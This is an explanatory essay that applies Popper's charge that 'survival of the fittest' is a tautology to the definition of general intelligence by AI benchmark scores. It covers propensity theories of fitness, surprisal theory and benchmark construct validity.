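# Is it circular to define general intelligence by benchmark performance? Popper's objection to fitness as survival, applied to AI

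## What was Popper's objection to defining fitness as survival?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that natural selection comes close to being a tautology, a statement that is true by the meaning of its words, so that no observation could count against it. If "fit" means "survives", then "the fittest survive" means only that the survivors survive. Critics of intelligence testing make the same complaint about psychologists who define intelligence by test scores and then explain the scores by intelligence, and it has since been raised about artificial intelligence (AI).

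AI researchers compare their systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance several hundred mathematics problems with one mark for each correct answer. Many of these researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that does well across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, usually at or above human level. They disagree about how to define it more precisely. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares a range of definitions, including OpenAI's, which is based on outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". It also recounts the older charge that nobody can validate a measure of human intelligence without appealing to intelligence tests, and cites Popper in support. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) extends the point to tests for animals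 and machines, arguing that because the testers start without a principled notion of intelligence, "the ability is finally defined from what the test measures". Anyone who then explains a system's high score by its general intelligence seems to be in the same position as a biologist who defines fitness as survival and then explains survival by fitness. How serious a problem this is depends on what, if anything, was wrong with the biologist's explanation.

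### Natural selection and the slogan

Natural selection is Charles Darwin's explanation of how living things come to suit their surroundings. The psychologist Fred Leavitt, in *Survival of the Fittest*, reduces it to three principles: individuals vary; some variations affect fitness, and through it survival and reproduction; and parents pass on at least some of those variations. Over generations, the helpful variants become more common. In industrial England, for example, soot blackened the tree trunks on which moths rest, so dark moths became harder to see than pale ones and grew more common. "Fitness" here loosely means how well an organism or trait is suited to survive and reproduce in a given environment, and the dispute is over how to define it precisely.

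The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". According to TalkOrigins, a website that answers creationist arguments, Darwin added it to the title of his chapter on natural selection in the fifth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1869). The Nature Institute's *Dogma and Doubt* quotes Darwin calling Spencer's expression "more accurate" than his own.

In 1879 the novelist Samuel Butler charged that natural selection was a truism, since survival rates determine who counts as fit and the word "fittest" therefore adds nothing. He still thought the truism was true and important. In a passage quoted on the blog Evolving Thoughts, he grants that no adaptation could have come about unless the forms best fitted to their conditions were generally the most likely to survive, but he denies that stating this explains much, calling it "little—if at all—better than a truism".

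In the middle of the twentieth century, biologists themselves began calling survival of the fittest a tautology. Krohs (2006), in *The changeful fate of a groundbreaking insight*, dates the principle's change from a disputed discovery into a tautology to that period. A 1958 genetics textbook co-written by Theodosius Dobzhansky described the fittest as "nothing more remarkable than the producer of the greatest number of children and grandchildren". According to Evolving Thoughts' *The tautology problem* (2009), biologists after the Nazis wanted to strip "fit" of any suggestion of strength or moral worth, which they did by defining it as a count of descendants. In 1959, I. Michael Lerner wrote that if capacity to reproduce is the criterion of fitness, then the statement that individuals with the most offspring are the fittest is "merely a definition". In 1960, the biologist C. H. Waddington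 also called natural selection a tautology, but he did not mean it as a criticism. He thought it stated "an inevitable although previously unrecognized relation".

So Popper did not invent the charge. He took it over from people who admired the theory, and gave it a sharper point.

### Popper's argument

Popper's objection came from his view that a scientific theory must be incompatible with some possible observation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Einstein's theory of relativity met this standard because it implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, which astronomers could have found to be false in 1919 but did not. Popper thought psychoanalysis failed it because its followers could accommodate any human behaviour. A tautology fails completely, because no possible observation could contradict it. His example, in a 1978 paper that Critical Rationalism's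 *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution* (2010) excerpts, was "All tables are tables", which explains nothing about tables.

He had applied this standard to Darwin in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), in a passage on pages 241–242. There does not seem to be "much difference, if any", he wrote, between asserting that those that survive are the fittest and asserting that those that survive are those that survive. His reason was that we have "no other criterion of fitness" than survival. Spelled out, the argument runs:

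1. Biologists explain why some organisms survived by saying that they were the fittest.
2. The only way to find out which organisms were the fittest is to see which survived.
3. So "the fittest" picks out the survivors and adds no further information about them.
4. Put "the survivors" in place of "the fittest", and the explanation becomes "the survivors survived".

The argument depends mostly on the second step and on the inference from it to the third. Even if biologists can learn about fitness in only one way, that alone does not show that fitness is nothing more than what they observe.

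Earlier in the same book, in pages that also appeared in Croatian as *O evolucijskoj epistemologiji*, Popper was more careful about how much of Darwinism he meant. He argued that calling an animal well adapted so far is roughly saying that it has the features that have let it survive so far, and that this part of the theory is a logical truism. Other parts are factual, such as the claims that there is an environment with a definite structure and that it changes slowly enough for life to keep up (the Sun might have exploded). Given those facts, and organisms that are sensitive to change, only lineages that produce mutations can last, since some of the mutations will happen to suit future conditions. So wherever we find life in a changing world, it will be well adapted. This conclusion follows almost by logic from premises that could have been false.

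This largely explains the phrase "almost tautological", which Popper repeated in his 1974 intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*. The philosopher David Hull objected that a theory either is a tautology or is not. In the autobiography, Popper describes Darwinism as "situational logic". In a world of limited constancy containing things of limited variability, some variants will fit the conditions and persist, while others will clash with them and disappear. If that world also contains bodies that reproduce with variation, selection becomes "almost logically necessary". Popper says "almost" because such a world might not exist. Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, defends the phrase differently, arguing that the theory is not fundamentally a tautology but that, without a real test of adaptation, its users can easily start treating it as one. Both readings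 have support in the texts, and Popper does not seem to have distinguished between them.

Popper accepted evolution as a fact and objected to the theory of its mechanism. Darwinism seems to imply that wherever life reproduces with variation, selection will in time produce a rich variety of forms. He imagined explorers finding life on Mars that consisted of exactly three species of bacteria, genetically similar to three species on Earth. Nobody would give up Darwinism. Biologists would conclude that, of all the mutants that had arisen, only these three were "sufficiently well adjusted to survive", and they would reason the same way about one species, or none. Since any number of species is compatible with the theory, Popper concluded that it does not really predict variety and so cannot really explain it. Someone might reply that it predicts variety under favourable conditions, but he saw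 hardly any way to describe those conditions in general terms, except as the ones in which variety emerges.

He then turned to adaptation, where he found the theory even weaker. As biologists use their terms, a species that was not adapted would have died out, and a species that died out must have been ill adapted. On page 199 of *Unended Quest*, Popper writes that adaptation or fitness "is defined by modern evolutionists as survival value" and "can be measured by actual success in survival". He adds that there is "hardly any possibility of testing a theory as feeble as this".

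The sentence contains two different notions, survival value and actual success. Survival value is most naturally read as how much a trait would help an organism stay alive in a given environment, whereas actual success is what happened. A perfectly camouflaged moth that dies in a forest fire had high survival value but did not survive. Popper objects that biologists define fitness as potential but measure it by actual success, so they never test the potential independently. Philosophers who later treated fitness as a propensity, a tendency that may or may not show itself on a given occasion, started from the same distinction but drew a more optimistic conclusion.

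Popper did not dismiss the theory. He credited it with one true prediction, that evolution proceeds by small steps, though Dolbeault thinks this helps little because some vitalist and Lamarckian theories predict the same. Popper also said that astronomers can explain a particular eclipse by predicting it, but biologists can do nothing similar for a particular evolutionary change, except perhaps for changes in the genes of a population within one species. Yet he called the theory "invaluable". When bacteria adapt to penicillin, for example, natural selection suggests that a mechanism is at work and lets researchers study it in detail. He called the theory, without meaning it as an insult, a "metaphysical research programme", a framework that is not itself testable but guides scientists towards theories that are.

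### Three charges in one

Popper's objection combines three charges, and some can be true when others are false. The definition may be circular, using, openly or not, the very thing it is meant to define or explain, as when a biologist defines fitness as survival and then explains survival by fitness. The explanation may be empty, because it would have held whatever had happened and so gives no reason why things went one way and not another. And there may be no measure of fitness independent of survival, so that nobody can tell which organisms were fit except by checking which ones survived.

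Suppose a hundred dark moths and a hundred pale ones spend a summer in a wood with sooty trunks, and by autumn sixty dark moths and twenty pale ones are still alive.

A definition of fitness can be circular even when the naturalist using it has a testable explanation. Suppose she defines the fitter kind of moth as the kind with more survivors. Saying that the dark moths survived because they were fitter would then be circular. But her actual explanation is that birds have trouble seeing dark wings against soot, which could have turned out false. She had also compared wings and bark with a light meter in spring and forecast the result from the readings, without counting survivors. Leavitt makes the same point about cheetahs. It would be a tautology to say that some cheetahs outbreed others because they are fitter, but the claim that leg length contributes to their success is an ordinary hypothesis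 that could be wrong.

Her colleague's theory is empty but not circular. He defines fitness as how closely the wing matches the bark, measured with a light meter, so his definition doesn't mention survival. But he maintains that the better-matched kind always survives unless something interferes, and he blames every exception on an interference he never identifies. If the pale moths had survived instead, he would have kept his theory and claimed that something had interfered. Leavitt suspects biologists of the same habit. He writes that if long-legged cheetahs raised fewer young than others, evolutionists would stay calm and point to fragile bones, weak immune systems, fussy mates or factors as yet unknown.

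A definition of fitness can have just one of these faults, the lack of an independent measure. Suppose the dark moths survived because they had inherited a chemical that blocks a virus, and no laboratory can yet detect it. A third naturalist defines fitness as having this chemical. The definition is not circular. The explanation is not empty either, because it would be false if the dark moths had merely been lucky, and then their offspring should do no better than other moths when the virus returns. But for now, the only evidence that a moth carries the chemical is that it or its relatives survived.

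In *Objective Knowledge*, Popper derives the rest of his objection from the lack of a measure of fitness independent of survival. The virus case shows that this derivation needs a further premise, because the explanation there has content even without such a measure. The Mars example is mainly about the theory's emptiness, which an independent measure would only partly fix. If explorers could measure fitness independently, they could check whether the three surviving species had been better adjusted than the ones that vanished, which would put the theory at risk of refutation. They still could not work out from the theory how many species to expect.

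### Did Popper take it back?

In "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind", published in the journal *Dialectica* in 1978, Popper announced a "recantation". He was puzzled that Waddington had called natural selection a tautology while crediting it with enormous explanatory power, since a tautology explains nothing. He found similar passages in the leading Darwinists Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and George Gaylord Simpson, and admitted that under their influence he too had belonged "among the culprits". He still regarded natural selection as a successful research programme, but he had changed his mind about its "testability and logical status".

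Readers disagree about how much Popper retracted. Dolbeault reports that Michael Bradie and Sven Ove Hansson take Popper at his word that he had moved in Darwinism's favour. TalkOrigins also counts the 1978 paper as a recantation, but "rather weakly done". Dolbeault himself argues that Popper never changed his mind on the main point, because the paper makes the theory testable only by narrowing it. Darwin had added a theory of sexual selection, on which some traits spread because mates prefer them, even though they do nothing for survival. The narrowed theory leaves this out and so implies that such traits should not exist, a testable claim that the peacock's tail refutes. Restoring sexual selection makes the theory as hard to test as before. Popper thus left Darwinists to choose between a testable theory that is false and a broader, barely testable one, which biologists hold today.

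Dolbeault seems right about testability, at least for the theory as biologists now understand it. Popper did soften his tone. In 1974 he called the theory "not testable", but in 1978 he admitted that some experimental tests exist and that we can watch selection happening in the dark moths, while insisting that severe tests are hard to find. Dolbeault can answer that Popper already wavered between "not testable" and "hardly testable" in 1974. On tautology, though, the recantation looks genuine. Nothing can refute a statement that is true by the meaning of its words, so if the peacock's tail refutes natural selection in its narrow form, that form was never a tautology.

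Popper had already used the example of the peacock's tail in 1974. In a note to the sentence about the feeble theory, he described sexual selection as partly an attempt to explain "falsifying instances" of that theory, but an untestable theory has no falsifying instances. He also called the tail a handicap to survival, although peacocks have survived. Anyone who makes that claim must be judging the tail by something other than whether peacocks survived, and so must have the other criterion of fitness that Popper had said we lack.

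## How have philosophers of biology answered the objection?

If the peacock's tail is a handicap even though peacocks survive, fitness cannot be the same thing as survival. Most philosophers of biology have instead treated fitness as a propensity, a tendency to survive and reproduce that an organism has because of its physical make-up and surroundings, whether or not it does either. Robert Brandon proposed this in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty did so in 1979.

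### Fitness as a propensity

*Tautology*, the US National Center for Science Education's reply to a creationist textbook, compares fitness to a familiar tendency, the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and an organism can likewise be fit and still leave no offspring.

Mills and Beatty made the point with a story they took from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Identical twins are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one, and the other goes on to have children. The twins had the same bodies and surroundings, so they had the same prospects, and only luck separated them. But anyone who equates fitness with actual offspring has to call the survivor fitter. Popper's argument replaced "the fittest" with "the survivors", and the example shows that this substitution fails because the two phrases can refer to different organisms.

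Brandon also gave a formula, which became the standard one. The fitness of an organism O in an environment E is its expected number of offspring:

A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ

Each Qᵢ is a number of offspring the organism might have, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability that it has exactly that many. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) gives the example of an organism with a 1/2 chance of no offspring, a 1/4 chance of one, and a 1/8 chance each of two and three. Its expected number of offspring is 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.875. This figure need not be a whole number, because it is roughly the average the organism would have if it could live its life over and over in identical circumstances.

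This definition still mentions offspring, so it may look as circular as the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* answers that all tendencies are defined by their effects. "Magnetic" means, roughly, disposed to attract iron, yet a magnet's being magnetic explains why the filings moved, because the tendency is distinct from the movement and rests on the magnet's molecular structure. A tendency alone explains little. If we are told that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn only that an ordinary knock was enough to break it. The explanation improves when someone finds the flaw in the glass, or when a naturalist finds that the surviving moths had soot-coloured wings.

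### Equal averages, unequal prospects

A problem with Brandon's formula soon emerged. Suppose that organisms of one type always leave two offspring, while those of another leave either none or four, with equal chance. The expected number is two for both types, so the formula assigns them equal fitness. But they do very differently in the long run, and how differently depends on whether all organisms of the second type have the same outcome in each generation or their outcomes are independent.

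In this example, the weather affects all members of the boom-or-bust type at once, so each leaves four offspring in a good year and none in a bad one. Members of the steady type always leave two. Each type starts with a single founder that reproduces without a mate and then dies. After ten generations, the steady line has 1,024 members. The boom-or-bust line survives only if all ten years are good, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and it then has 1,048,576 members. Its expected size is also 1,024, although it has almost certainly died out. Biologists therefore use the geometric mean for such cases, which is found by multiplying the growth rates together and taking the root. It is √(2 × 2) = 2 for the steady type and √(0 × 4) = 0 for the boom-or-bust type.

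If each organism's luck is independent instead, the difference is smaller. A single boom-or-bust founder then has about a 54% chance that its line will eventually die out, but with a hundred founders the chance that every line dies out is negligible. Even so, the type's share tends to shrink in a small population. Sober shows this with a milder case (one offspring or three), and his method works here too. With two organisms of each type, the steady pair leaves four offspring, and the boom-or-bust pair leaves none, four or eight, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The steady type therefore makes up 100%, 50% or 33% of the next generation, or about 58% on average, even though both types have the same expected number of offspring. This happens because a type's share is a fraction, and the average of a fraction need not equal the fraction you get by dividing the averages.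 Brandon's formula would be enough to forecast how many organisms of each type there will be, but natural selection concerns each type's share of the population.

In 1990 Brandon repaired the formula by subtracting "some function of the variance", which measures how widely offspring numbers spread around their average. He left the function to be filled in from the details of each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these details are endless. Sometimes the lopsidedness of the spread matters too, sometimes a high variance is an advantage, and competitors keep evolving counter-strategies that change what counts. On this view Brandon has an open-ended set of measures rather than a definition. The repair also risks bringing back Popper's problem, because a biologist who could choose the function after seeing which type had won could make any winner come out fittest. It avoids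 this problem only if something like the pattern of good and bad years determines the function.

Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, add further counterexamples. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes all of those offspring sterile, so a formula based only on the next generation does not reflect the damage. And if two organisms have the same expected number of offspring, the one that tends to breed earlier is fitter, other things being equal. Pence and Ramsey argue that all these counterexamples count against the formula but not against the idea that fitness is a propensity. Their own formula covers every line of descent that an organism might found. It weights the logarithm of each line's size by the line's probability and gives the average growth per generation as time goes to infinity.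 It ranks an organism that is certain to leave one offspring above one with an even chance of none or two, since the latter's line will almost surely die out. The formula requires some assumptions about the population, for example that its size does not fluctuate chaotically.

Sober doubts that better mathematics can save the propensity view in every case. When chance affects each organism's reproduction independently, the biologist John Gillespie's approximation for fitness is the average number of offspring minus the variance divided by the population size. The variance of the boom-or-bust type is 4, so its fitness is reduced by 0.004 offspring in a population of a thousand and by 0.4 in a population of ten. Sober imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two always have two calves, and each of the other two has an equal chance of having one or three. The cows have no effect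 on one another, yet the fitness of the variable type depends on how many cows there are. He concludes that fitness in such cases is not a propensity of the organism. Millstein, in *Probability in Biology*, defends the view by including the population in the definition of fitness and by describing fitness with the whole distribution of possible offspring numbers.

Millstein's answer seems to be enough to meet Popper's objection. The twins had the same prospects whether or not any single number can summarize those prospects. Ranking organisms by fitness is harder, because the ranking can change with the choice of summary.

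### Judging the design before counting survivors

A propensity can be real but hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two populations whose fitnesses biologists have measured at 7 to 3, but whose offspring in some later generation come out at 5 to 5. The measurement may have been right and the change due to drift, which is change from chance alone, or the measurement may have been wrong. If the biologists got their 7 to 3 by counting earlier offspring, drift might have produced that ratio too, and checking it against still earlier counts raises the same problem. They need a way to learn about fitness other than counting offspring.

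The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that biologists had a standard of fitness independent of survival. In 1976 the journalist Tom Bethell had claimed in *Harper's* that Darwin's theory was close to collapse. Darwin had modelled natural selection on pigeon breeding, and Bethell pointed out that breeders know which birds they want before they start, whereas nature has no goal and so supplies no standard of fitness apart from survival. Gould replied in *Darwin's Untimely Burial* that a change in the environment supplies the standard. Once the climate or the landscape has changed, some traits are "superior a priori as designs for living in new environments", and an engineer could identify them before seeing which animals survive. The mammoth's shaggy coat, for example, evolved after the climate got colder.

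The naturalist with the light meter judged her moths this way. A comment on the Evolving Thoughts blog post *Tautology 5a* (2009) quotes the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, who also sees "nothing tautological" in saying that dark moths are harder to spot on dark trees.

Gould also showed that the claim that better-designed organisms tend to survive could have been false, since some scientists had denied it. Alpheus Hyatt, a nineteenth-century American palaeontologist, believed that lineages age as individuals do, and that in a lineage's old age the best-designed animals die and deformed ones replace them. Others held that the Irish elk died out because its antlers inevitably grew larger with each generation, until the animals got caught in trees or sank into bogs. Scientists rejected these theories because of the evidence, which would not have been needed if the theories had contradicted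 a tautology. Gould did concede that Bethell was right about much of the mathematical literature, where hypothetical genes compete in computer simulations and have no design to inspect.

The engineering answer is hard to generalise. Suppose we define the fitter organism as the one that better solves the "design problems" its environment sets, a formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Daniel Dennett. It is unclear how to count these problems or weigh one against another. If dark wings hid a moth from birds but also made it overheat in the sun, we could not use a light meter to determine whether it was better off overall. And if every design problem is ultimately the problem of leaving descendants, the definition is circular again. So engineers can often say which version of a trait is better for a given purpose, but they can rarely quantify the fitness of a whole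 organism.

Dolbeault explains that Popper thought it very difficult to determine adaptation independently of survival. The moths suggest that it is sometimes easy, at least for one trait in one wood. Biologists can then combine the two approaches. The encyclopedia suggests roughly this, treating good design as what fitness is and the tendency to leave offspring as a fallible measure of it. In *Fitness As a Function*, Byerly similarly distinguishes the actual rate at which a genotype spreads from how well adapted the organisms are, and complains that philosophers on both sides of the propensity debate had overlooked the distinction.

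### Does Darwin's theory need the principle?

Even if fitness is a respectable concept, "the fittest survive" may still be an empty sentence. Brandon stated it more carefully as the principle of natural selection: if one organism is better adapted than another in some environment, it will probably have more offspring there. Under the propensity definition of "better adapted", the principle means that an organism with a stronger tendency to leave offspring will probably leave more of them, which we can know without studying any organisms. *Fitness and Explanation* (1988) calls the principle "virtually analytic", meaning more or less true by the meaning of its words. It also quotes Brandon, who had accepted in 1981 that the principle "has no biological content" and still considered it the most important part of the theory.

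The philosopher Kenneth Waters argued in 1986 that the propensity interpretation does not answer the critics' main complaint, which was about the principle that fitter organisms will probably reproduce more. He thought the critics were wrong to suppose that Darwin's theory depends on this principle. The theory includes the claim that some organisms are fitter than others, and biologists infer from this that the fitter ones will probably reproduce more. Similarly, a gambler who discovers that a die is weighted towards six has learned something informative, and can infer that it will probably land on six without an extra law that dice weighted towards six tend to do so.

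Some philosophers have defended the principle by arguing that it unifies explanations that would otherwise look unrelated, such as those for dark moths and shaggy mammoths. Brandon came to treat it as a guide to research, with a specific, testable version for each population, a view close to Popper's "metaphysical research programme". But Waters seems right about the logic. The testable claim is that dark wings improve a moth's chances in a sooty wood, and the general principle adds no further prediction.

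Mary Williams and Alexander Rosenberg argued that evolutionary theory should treat fitness as a primitive, a term that a theory uses without defining it, much as geometry can use "point". One reason is that the physical basis of fitness varies. It is fur in one animal and wing colour in another, so no single physical description could replace the word, even though two organisms that are physically alike in the same surroundings must be equally fit.

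Rohtmets (2021), in *Is 'Fitness' a Primitive or a Propensity?*, argues that those who leave fitness undefined agree with propensity theorists about what fitness is but disagree about what a definition must achieve. Williams and Rosenberg would accept only a definition that reduced fitness to something else within the theory, while propensity theorists ask for less. If so, the choice between them matters little here. Leaving fitness undefined removes the circular definition, but people can still reason in a circle with an undefined word. Rohtmets imagines someone who says Birmingham has more dark moths than pale ones because the dark ones are fitter, and who, when asked how she knows they are fitter, answers that there are more of them. She could avoid the circle by citing the soot, which camouflages dark moths.

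### Independent grounds

By the test that emerges from this debate, a concept is not empty if something other than the outcome it is meant to explain determines its value. The moths' fitness depends on wing colour and soot, and the twins' fitness depends on the bodies and surroundings they share. If fitness depended only on the number of survivors, it could not explain that number.

Passing the test allows biologists to use some outcomes to predict others. They can estimate fitness from last year's moths and apply the estimate to this year's, as long as they have some way to rule out drift. Passing does not guarantee that anyone can measure the concept, as in the case of the moths with the undetectable chemical, and it does not stop a theory's users from explaining away every failed forecast.

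Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, recently applied much the same test to psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Surprisal theory holds that a word is harder to read the less predictable it is. To measure predictability, researchers use a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. The word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so improbable words have high surprisal. In the form that Cotterell discusses, the theory is:

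difficulty = a × surprisal + b

Here a is a positive constant and b is a baseline that may vary with the preceding words. The theory fails to specify which language model to use, and for practically any pattern of difficulty there is one that fits.

Suppose that after "She poured the", readers find "tea", "milk" and "gravel" increasingly hard, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. We can build a model that fits by raising e to the power of minus each difficulty and rescaling the results to add up to one. The model gives "tea" a probability of about 67%, "milk" 24% and "gravel" 9%. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, and adding a baseline of 0.59 to each reproduces the difficulties exactly. If readers had instead found "gravel" the easiest and "tea" the hardest, the same method would have produced a model with "gravel" as the most probable word, and it would have fitted just as well.

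Cotterell compares this to survival of the fittest and grants that no supporter of the theory said that just any model would do. For about two decades, researchers mostly assumed that the right model was the one that best captured ordinary written text. That assumption gave the theory independent grounds, since researchers can fit a model to text without measuring reading times. The independence is not perfect, because the people who write text also read it. The assumption also led to the risky prediction that as models get better at predicting text, their surprisals should get better at predicting reading times.

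For a while, language models matched human reading data better as they grew. In 2023, Oh and Schuler reported that the match improves only up to a point and gets worse as models grow beyond it. Later studies found the same pattern across four families of models and four collections of reading data, and it persisted when researchers removed the reading materials from the models' training text. Cotterell mentions two possible replies, that the middle layers of large models may still track reading well and that models of conversation might do better than models of web text. But if the results hold, the assumption that gave the theory its content was false.

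Researchers could avoid this result by choosing whichever model best fits the reading times. Some come close to this by comparing many models and reporting those that fit best, or even by training a model on the reading times. Cotterell objects that this lets the reading times determine the model, and proposes deriving it instead from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their working memory.

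The paper says the propensity interpretation solved the problem in biology by making "organisms with higher propensities reproduce more" a claim that could be false. Waters thought the interpretation could not rescue that claim from circularity, but Cotterell's remedy does not depend on it. The remedy uses the other half of the interpretation, which requires the propensity to rest on an organism's body, behaviour and surroundings, which someone can examine before the organism reproduces.

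## How does the objection apply to defining general intelligence by benchmark scores?

A benchmark score is an outcome, as survival is, and people cite general intelligence to explain it much as they cite fitness to explain survival. The other terms of Popper's argument have counterparts too:

| In biology | In AI |
|---|---|
| Organism | AI system |
| Environment | Set of tasks |
| Survival | Benchmark score |
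| Fitness | General intelligence |
| "The fittest survive" | "The most intelligent score highest" |
| Fitness as a propensity: being able to survive | Intelligence as a propensity: being able to do well |
| Dark wings and sooty bark | Whatever in the system and the tasks leads to right answers |

Suppose model A answers 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. A researcher says A scored higher because it is more intelligent. If by "intelligence" she means the score on this benchmark, she has said only that A scored higher because it scored higher. Her explanation rests on the general statement that more intelligent models score higher on this benchmark, which is a tautology under her definition. "A is more intelligent than B" is not a tautology even under that definition, since B could have scored higher.

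Then A gets 40 on a new benchmark, and B gets 65. She can keep her claim despite this result, because she defines intelligence as the score on the old benchmark. The new one must therefore measure something else, and A is still the more intelligent model. Alternatively, she could redefine intelligence as the average of the two scores. A's average is 65 and B's is 67.5, so B becomes the more intelligent model, and she can explain its higher average by its greater intelligence. Either way, no result on the new benchmark could have shown that her explanation was wrong. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises a similar problem with defining the intelligence of AI agents by IQ scores: some people do well on one IQ test and badly on another, so the verdict depends heavily on who made the test.

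She would have even more freedom if she never said which benchmark she meant. A missed ten questions on the old one. If B got six of those right, a benchmark of just those six would give B 100% and A zero. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, makes the general point that if intelligence is the ability to pass intelligence tests, somebody can design a test to defeat any given agent. Bruiger concludes that there cannot be a fixed test of general intelligence, which seems too strong. It follows only that anyone who uses a fixed test needs a reason for choosing its tasks other than which systems pass them. Surprisal theory lacked such a reason until researchers found one, independent of reading times, for preferring some language models to others.

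The researcher might do better to treat intelligence as a propensity, so that "A is more intelligent" means that A is *able* to do better. This separates intelligence from any single score. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model might get 90 on Monday and 86 on Tuesday, much as identical twins can have different fates because lightning strikes only one of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) warns that repeated attempts at one task can produce wildly different results. AI researchers have an advantage over biologists here, because they can give a model the same questions a thousand times, while an organism cannot repeat its life.

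Still, attributing A's score of 90 to an ability to do well on this benchmark explains little. We learn only that the score was not a fluke. Bruiger compares such explanations to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works because of its "dormitive principle". To explain more, the researcher would have to find out what in A produces the right answers, or show that the ability extends beyond the benchmark.

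### Who makes the charge?

The passage on circularity in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' paper is about tests of human intelligence. It attributes the charge of circularity to the psychologists Edwin Boring and Ken Richardson, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, and Popper. The reference list gives Popper's *Knowledge and the Body-Mind Problem*, without a page number. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as a set of lectures on how mind and body interact, how consciousness evolved, and what Popper called World 3, the things that human minds produce, such as the knowledge in books. The description does not mention intelligence tests. The list includes neither *Objective Knowledge* nor *Unended Quest*, the books in which Popper objected to defining fitness as survival. The citation therefore does not establish that Popper made the charge against intelligence testing, and the parallel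 with fitness must be judged on its merits.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the criticisms of human testing mainly to argue that deciding what counts as intelligence, in people or machines, involves political and social choices. They don't directly accuse AGI benchmarks of circularity either. They also suggest that psychologists could reply to the criticism by no longer treating general intelligence as a cause and using the term as shorthand for the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together. AI researchers could likewise use "more intelligent" as shorthand for "scored higher on these tests". Nobody could then accuse them of giving an empty explanation, because they would not be explaining anything. But they would have to stop saying that one system scored higher than another *because* it is more intelligent.

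Bruiger applies the charge to AI more directly, arguing that it is tempting but circular to treat observed behaviour as an inner capacity and then use that capacity to explain the behaviour. Yet Bruiger also defines intelligence, in biological terms, as the ability to survive, which makes all living things "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". Bruiger admits that this sounds trivial. The definition also has the same problem that Popper found in fitness, since every species alive today counts as intelligent enough for its surroundings, whatever it does.

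### A benchmark is only a sample

The parallel with biology fails because people care about survival and benchmark scores for different reasons. Biologists want to explain survival and reproduction, so even a biologist who wrongly defined fitness as survival would be counting something that mattered to her. Hardly anybody cares whether a model can solve a particular set of a hundred mathematics problems whose answers are already known. People care about the score because they take it as a sign of how the model would do at other tasks, such as checking an engineer's calculations or teaching algebra. Biologists also generalise, from last year's moths to this year's, but they are predicting the same kind of outcome that they counted.

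If the questions were a random sample of all the tasks people care about, statisticians could estimate from a score of 90 out of 100 that a model would succeed on roughly 83% to 94% of those tasks. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that matter, and benchmark designers have reasons to prefer tasks a computer can mark. Standard margins of error don't apply to a sample chosen this way.

Researchers therefore need other evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. They often don't provide it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half used a contested definition of the property or didn't define it. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. These benchmarks may still be good, but their developers give users no independent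 reason to think so.

Survival also differs from a score in that nobody can fake it. Moths that evolve to survive better in a sooty wood have become fitter for that wood. But a developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, without making it better at anything else. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way. It advises evaluators to rephrase the questions, or ask similar but distinct ones, and see whether the score drops.

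A benchmark includes only a sample of tasks, which makes general intelligence harder to measure but also gives AI researchers an answer to Popper. He complained that we have no criterion of fitness other than survival. A researcher who uses "general intelligence" to mean an ability to do well across many kinds of task can check a score against tasks that the benchmark left out. A's score of 40 on the new benchmark then counts against the claim that A is more intelligent. This works only if she means more by "intelligence" than the score and says beforehand which other tasks would count.

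### Do scores define general intelligence or measure it?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how AI researchers usually treat scores on a collection of benchmarks as evidence for or against general intelligence. Evidence for a property does not define it, though proposals often mix the two. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) compared earlier proposals in a table, with one column for whether each was more of a test or more of a definition. It classed the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its written conversation from a human's, as a test.

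*The Benchmark Trap* quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that construct validation is needed whenever testers interpret a test as measuring a quality that is not "operationally defined". An operational definition equates a concept with the procedure for measuring it. A researcher who defines intelligence as a benchmark score therefore has nothing to validate, but cannot use intelligence to explain the score. Treating the score as a measurement of intelligence allows that explanation, but requires evidence that the measurement is accurate.

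Hendrycks and colleagues do some of each. They define AGI, without referring to any test, as an AI whose skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test scores. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI Score". OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience.

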